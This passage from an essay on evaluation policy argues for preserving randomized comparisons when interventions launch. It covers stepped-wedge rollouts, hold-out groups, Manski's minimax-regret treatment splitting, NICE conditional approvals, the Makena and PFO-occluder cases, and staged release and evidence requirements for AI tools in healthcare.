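Once almost everyone has an intervention, researchers can get a comparison only by taking it away from somebody, as METR tried to do with coding tools. Before launch, they only have to ask some people to wait, many of whom would have had to wait anyway.

### Letting chance decide who goes first

A hospital can rarely switch on a new tool everywhere at once, because its trainers can visit only a few wards at a time. If managers choose the order, the wards with the most enthusiastic staff tend to go first, and a later comparison partly measures that enthusiasm. Drawing lots for the order takes almost no effort, and the wards still waiting provide a fair control group until the rollout ends. The Saudi hospitals in the SCREEN trial randomized the order in which wards received their sepsis alert, using a stepped-wedge design.

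Random order also makes refusals less likely, because people in the control group give up nothing they could otherwise have had, unlike the women in the bone marrow transplant trials. The method works badly if people can get the intervention elsewhere, or if its effects take longer to appear than the rollout lasts. A six-month rollout can show whether an alert gets antibiotics to patients sooner, but not whether a screening programme prevents deaths from cancer.

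### Hold-out groups

A hold-out group keeps the comparison going after the launch. The company or health service gives the intervention to nearly everyone but leaves a small, randomly chosen share without it. With N users and a share h held out, the comparison is as precise as an even trial with this many people in each group:

people per group = 2 × h × (1 − h) × N

The table applies the formula to 100,000 users. The last column shows the smallest change that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting in an outcome that affects 10% of people.

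| Share held out | People without the intervention | Equivalent even trial, per group | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 2.7 points |
| 5% | 5,000 | 9,500 | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 10,000 | 18,000 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 points |

If a product is rolled out to 100,000 people with a 5% hold-out, 95,000 get it straight away, and the comparison is as precise as an evenly split trial with 19,000 participants. If a fifth of the hold-out group use a competitor's version that works equally well, this contamination reduces the equivalent trial size to about 12,200. Small hold-outs are also poor at measuring effects on rare outcomes. If an outcome affects one person in 1,000, the hold-out group would have about five cases, too few to show reliably whether the product had halved the risk.

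A hold-out is easy to defend under clinical equipoise but harder once there is good evidence of an important benefit, as there was with the Covid-19 vaccines. Consent also matters. Few people would object if a company tested a new menu on them without asking, but an ethics committee should decide whether a hospital may withhold a sepsis warning.

Pressure to end a hold-out starts early. Sales staff want the remaining customers, and staff on wards without the tool ask why they cannot have it. Giving the product to the last 5,000 people ends the comparison and increases the number of users by only about 5%, but each request looks reasonable because it affects so few people. A company or hospital can better resist this pressure if it fixes the end date before launch and lets only an independent committee see the interim results, as RECOVERY did.

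### Manski's case for dividing treatment

The economist Charles Manski argues for a much more even split when the effects of a new treatment are uncertain. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009), he compares the health planner to an investor who does not know which of two assets will do better and buys some of each. One of his rules, minimax regret, works as follows:

1. For each way the facts might turn out, work out how much health the population would lose compared with the best possible choice. This loss is the regret.
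2. Choose the split that makes the largest possible regret as small as possible.

If the new treatment might gain G per patient or lose L compared with the old one, the rule gives it to this share of patients:

share = G / (G + L)

In the York example, a treatment would either add 0.06 QALYs per patient or lose 0.04. Giving it to everyone risks a regret of 0.04, and giving it to nobody risks 0.06. Giving it to 60% of patients limits the regret to 0.024 in either case. If the planner chooses the 60% at random, the whole health service becomes a trial, and the planner can change the share as results arrive.

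The rule ignores how likely each possibility is. If they are equally likely, treating everyone has an expected gain of 0.01 QALYs per patient, while treating 60% has an expected gain of 0.006. Better decisions later could easily make up for this difference, but a small hold-out would usually provide enough evidence to make them. The case for a 60:40 split therefore rests more on caution about the worst outcome than on the needs of research. Some people will also dislike giving different treatments to patients with the same condition. Manski replies that these patients are treated equally in one sense, because no patient is more likely than another to get a given treatment.

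In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2009), Manski proposed that regulators let a company sell a limited quantity of a new drug while its trials continued, and raise the limit as the evidence improved. This would leave more patients available for the trials than full approval would. But a sales limit would not create a comparison by itself, because doctors would still choose who got the drug.

### What happened to the studies NICE asked for

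Conditional approval depends on somebody carrying out the promised research. For more than twenty years, NICE has been able to recommend a treatment "only in research" or approve it with research, but it has rarely used the first option. OHE, a British health economics institute, counted 28 such recommendations from 2000 to 2019, or 3% of the total (OHE, 2020).

NICE also became more willing to let patients have the treatment in the meantime. *When does NICE recommend the use of health technologies* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013) found 29 final guidance documents with either kind of ruling up to January 2010, 86% of which included an "only in research" recommendation. *OP41 Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved By The National Institute For Health And Care Excellence* (Pijeira Perez and Hughes, 2025) covered only drugs but continued to September 2022, by which time most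 of the conditional rulings were approvals.

| Ruling on a drug | Number | Returned to NICE with new evidence | Met NICE's request in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in research | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Approval with research | 41 | 7 | 4 |

Restricted drugs were much more likely to be resubmitted with evidence, as one would expect if approval weakens a company's incentive to do research. The table probably exaggerates the difference, because many of the approvals were presumably too recent for their studies to be due. In a separate programme for very rare diseases, three of five conditionally approved treatments had been resubmitted, all with everything NICE had asked for. But most of the resubmissions in both programmes included studies that Pijeira Perez and Hughes considered at some risk of bias, or too unclear to judge.

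NICE had little power to make companies complete the studies it wanted. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) explain in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* that removing a treatment just because a study was missing did not seem ethical, so companies had no reason to take the threat of removal seriously. Officials from several countries described the same difficulty to Farmer, O'Toole and colleagues (2023) for *Early access schemes for innovative health technologies*. When a study failed, they had to take on more of the risk or withdraw a drug that patients were already using. Some of these failures were foreseeable, and the officials wanted someone to check that a study was feasible before access was granted, as well as contracts that set out clearly how a scheme would end.

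Medicare has a stronger version of conditional approval, because it can refuse to pay for a treatment unless the patient joins a study. This removes the option that slowed the transplant trials, where patients could get the same procedure outside research because insurers paid for it. Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, found 116 approved studies of 26 products and services since 2005. By July 2023, 28% were complete and 49% had reported some results. Researchers had stopped 12% early, and the status of another 14% was unknown. Janda and colleagues could not tell how many of the studies would have happened without the payment rule. About a fifth of the studies were registries, which follow treated patients and may have no control group.

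### Early approval of AI tools in the NHS

NICE's newer scheme for medical devices and software, early value assessment, depends on the same kind of promise. NICE began it in 2022 to get useful products to patients sooner. According to Jarrom (2025), in *Early health technology assessment*, the committee has to establish only that a product's benefits plausibly outweigh its harms, not that the product works.

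NICE's rulings on AI have varied. It said that software for analysing chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer needed more research. It let hospitals use four tools for detecting broken bones while they collected evidence for two years (Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI*). In October 2026 it recommended five tools that mark possible cancers on prostate scans (Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE*).

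Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), who carry out some of the assessments themselves, worry in *NICE's early value assessment* that the scheme will repeat the record on drugs. By May 2025 NICE had published 21 assessments, of which 19 recommended a product while evidence was collected. The plans for collecting it relied mostly on routine care data rather than randomised trials. The scheme had no agreed standards for data quality and no clear penalty for poor work beyond a greater risk of rejection later. One round of public funding had supported seven research projects. None of the products had completed its evidence collection, and Lovell and colleagues expected the first reassessments in 2026.

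Routine data can show how often staff use a tool and whether it slows them down. They are much less reliable for showing whether it improves care, because hospitals that adopt it first probably differ from the rest. Hospitals will start using the fracture tools at different times anyway. If NICE asked those that wanted one to draw lots for starting dates, much the same data collection would produce a randomised comparison.

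### Starting the trial before approval

American law now offers another way to protect the promised study. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must confirm the benefit later. Since Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act in December 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. Patients can then join while the drug is still hard to get elsewhere.

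The case of Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, suggests that starting a confirmatory trial before approval is not enough. Makena's trial had already begun when the FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011, but American doctors came to regard the injection as standard care, which made it difficult to recruit women who might get a placebo. Fewer than a quarter of the participants were in the United States, according to *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations* (Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues, 2020). The company announced in 2019 that the trial had found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Requiring recruitment to be nearly complete before approval would protect a trial much better, but patients would wait longer for the drug.

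### The heart device

A more drastic remedy is to withdraw access while a trial recruits. The closest thing to a test of this comes from an American heart device, where recruitment to the trial roughly doubled after one route to treatment closed.

About a quarter of adults have a patent foramen ovale, a flap-like opening between the upper chambers of the heart that usually closes after birth. It is harmless in most people, but a blood clot can pass through it and cause a stroke. The Amplatzer occluder closes the opening with two small mesh discs. In 2002 the FDA allowed its use in people who had repeated strokes despite drug treatment. It did so under a humanitarian device exemption, which is for devices that fewer than 4,000 Americans a year would need. RESPECT, a randomised trial comparing the device with drugs, enrolled its first patient in August 2003.

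St. Jude Medical's *AMPLATZER PFO Occluder for the Prevention of Recurrent Ischemic Stroke* (2016), the manufacturer's submission to the FDA's advisers, reports that the trial enrolled 74 patients a year while the exemption was in force and 144 a year afterwards. By 2006 the company had shipped about 9,700 devices under the exemption, but the trial had enrolled only 259 patients.

However, the exemption ended on 31 October 2006 because the estimated number of eligible patients had exceeded the legal limit (FDA, 2016), not to protect the trial. The researchers also extended the time allowed between a patient's stroke and enrolment from 180 days to 270, apparently in the same year. They had already extended it once and raised the age limit from 55 to 60. Recruitment also tends to speed up as more hospitals join a trial. The exemption probably slowed RESPECT, but it is unlikely to explain the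 whole difference.

Even with one route closed, doctors could still make off-label use of devices approved for a different kind of hole in the heart. At a meeting in March 2007, an FDA reviewer still described enrolment in the trials as "very slow", according to Medical Device Daily, a trade publication. The neurologist Steven Kittner told the meeting that off-label use was "the big gorilla in the room". The FDA could not control it, but Kittner suggested that Medicare could through its payment rules.

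RESPECT's investigators were more optimistic. In *Data that may shed some light on*, Carroll, Onorato, Saver and colleagues (2007) wrote that they were recruiting over 100 patients a year and would have enough by 2009, but enrolment lasted until 2011. Patients were still having the opening closed outside the trial, and most of those who withdrew from the control group were unhappy with their assignment or wanted the procedure. *Patent foramen ovale closure vs. medical therapy for cryptogenic stroke* reports that, across the trials of these devices, 20 times as many patients had the procedure outside a trial as within one.

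Even if the exemption caused all of the early delay, ending it sooner would have saved only about 20 months of an eight-year enrolment. At 144 patients a year, the first 259 would have taken about 1.8 years to enrol instead of 3.5. Strokes were also only half as common as the researchers had expected, which slowed the trial for a reason unrelated to early use. The trial's first analysis found nine strokes with the device and 16 without, a difference that chance could explain. Longer follow-up supported the device, and the FDA approved it in October 2016.

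A ban on use outside trials would have been hard on people who kept having strokes despite medication. When the exemption ended, the manufacturer opened a registry for these patients, which had enrolled just over 600 by 2016. An exception this narrow takes far fewer patients from a trial than general sale does, but it protects recruitment only if the regulator or insurers also limit the other ways of getting the treatment.

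### Staged release

Instead of restricting who gets an intervention, a regulator can restrict how much freedom it has at first. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
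2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake. Reviewers should find common errors quickly but will learn much less about rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3%, and after 500 without one, below about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. Each stage should therefore depend on what the reviewers have found as well as on the number of patients.

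A physician who reviews a prescription can tell whether it was a reasonable choice, but not whether the patient's skin improved more than it would have with an ordinary appointment, a cream from the pharmacy or no treatment, because every patient in the reviews has used the AI.

Staged release keeps the number of patients low at first, which leaves time to set up a comparison. Utah could offer a randomly chosen half of applicants an online appointment with a doctor instead, and ask both groups for photographs after three months. Either option would harm few people. With 500 patients in each group, the trial could detect a difference in improvement of about nine percentage points if half of the patients would improve anyway.

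### Who could require this for AI

Many software companies already use random assignment to test new features, but they usually measure business outcomes, such as whether customers stay, and have no general duty to publish the results. Large buyers are better placed to get useful evidence. A hospital group or government department could require in its contract that staff start using the tool in random order and that the supplier hand over the data. The main drawback for the buyer would be that some staff go without the tool for a few months. An employer can also forbid the control group to use a competitor's product at work, though METR's experience suggests that people who already rely on AI would resent this.

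Hold-outs suit some AI safety techniques but not those that guard against serious misuse. If a company left a random 1% of conversations without a safeguard, someone who started 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of getting at least one without it. Matched models avoid this because the company can test the unprotected copy in private. The company has to pay to run the later training twice, though it could try the comparison on a smaller model first. A company has little reason to pay for evidence that a technique it advertises achieves nothing, so a regulator or outside auditor would probably have to ask for it. Public research funders could pay for similar experiments on models that anyone can download.

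Random assignment is much less useful for AI rules, because there are so few leading companies. Dividing six of them into two groups of three would reveal almost nothing. An expiry date is more practical. If a rule lapses unless legislators renew it, its critics don't need a majority to remove it. But legislators may renew it out of habit or caution. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A legislature can make the review more serious by deciding in advance what evidence it will need, requiring companies to supply the data starting before the rule takes effect, and paying an independent agency to analyse them.

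Buyers also need a penalty they are willing to use. According to Farmer and colleagues, France lets drug companies set their own price during early access and later recovers anything above the value the evidence supports. A hospital could similarly pay a reduced price for an AI tool until the supplier completed the agreed comparison. If the study never appeared, the supplier would lose money but patients would keep the tool, which avoids the problem that made NICE's threats empty. Some officials doubted they could recover payments in their own countries, and one recalled a scheme in which the evidence pointed to a lower price but was too uncertain to justify one. A discount from the start would be simpler than recovering money later. Free chatbots have no price to reduce, so a government that wanted a comparison would have to order it or pay for it.
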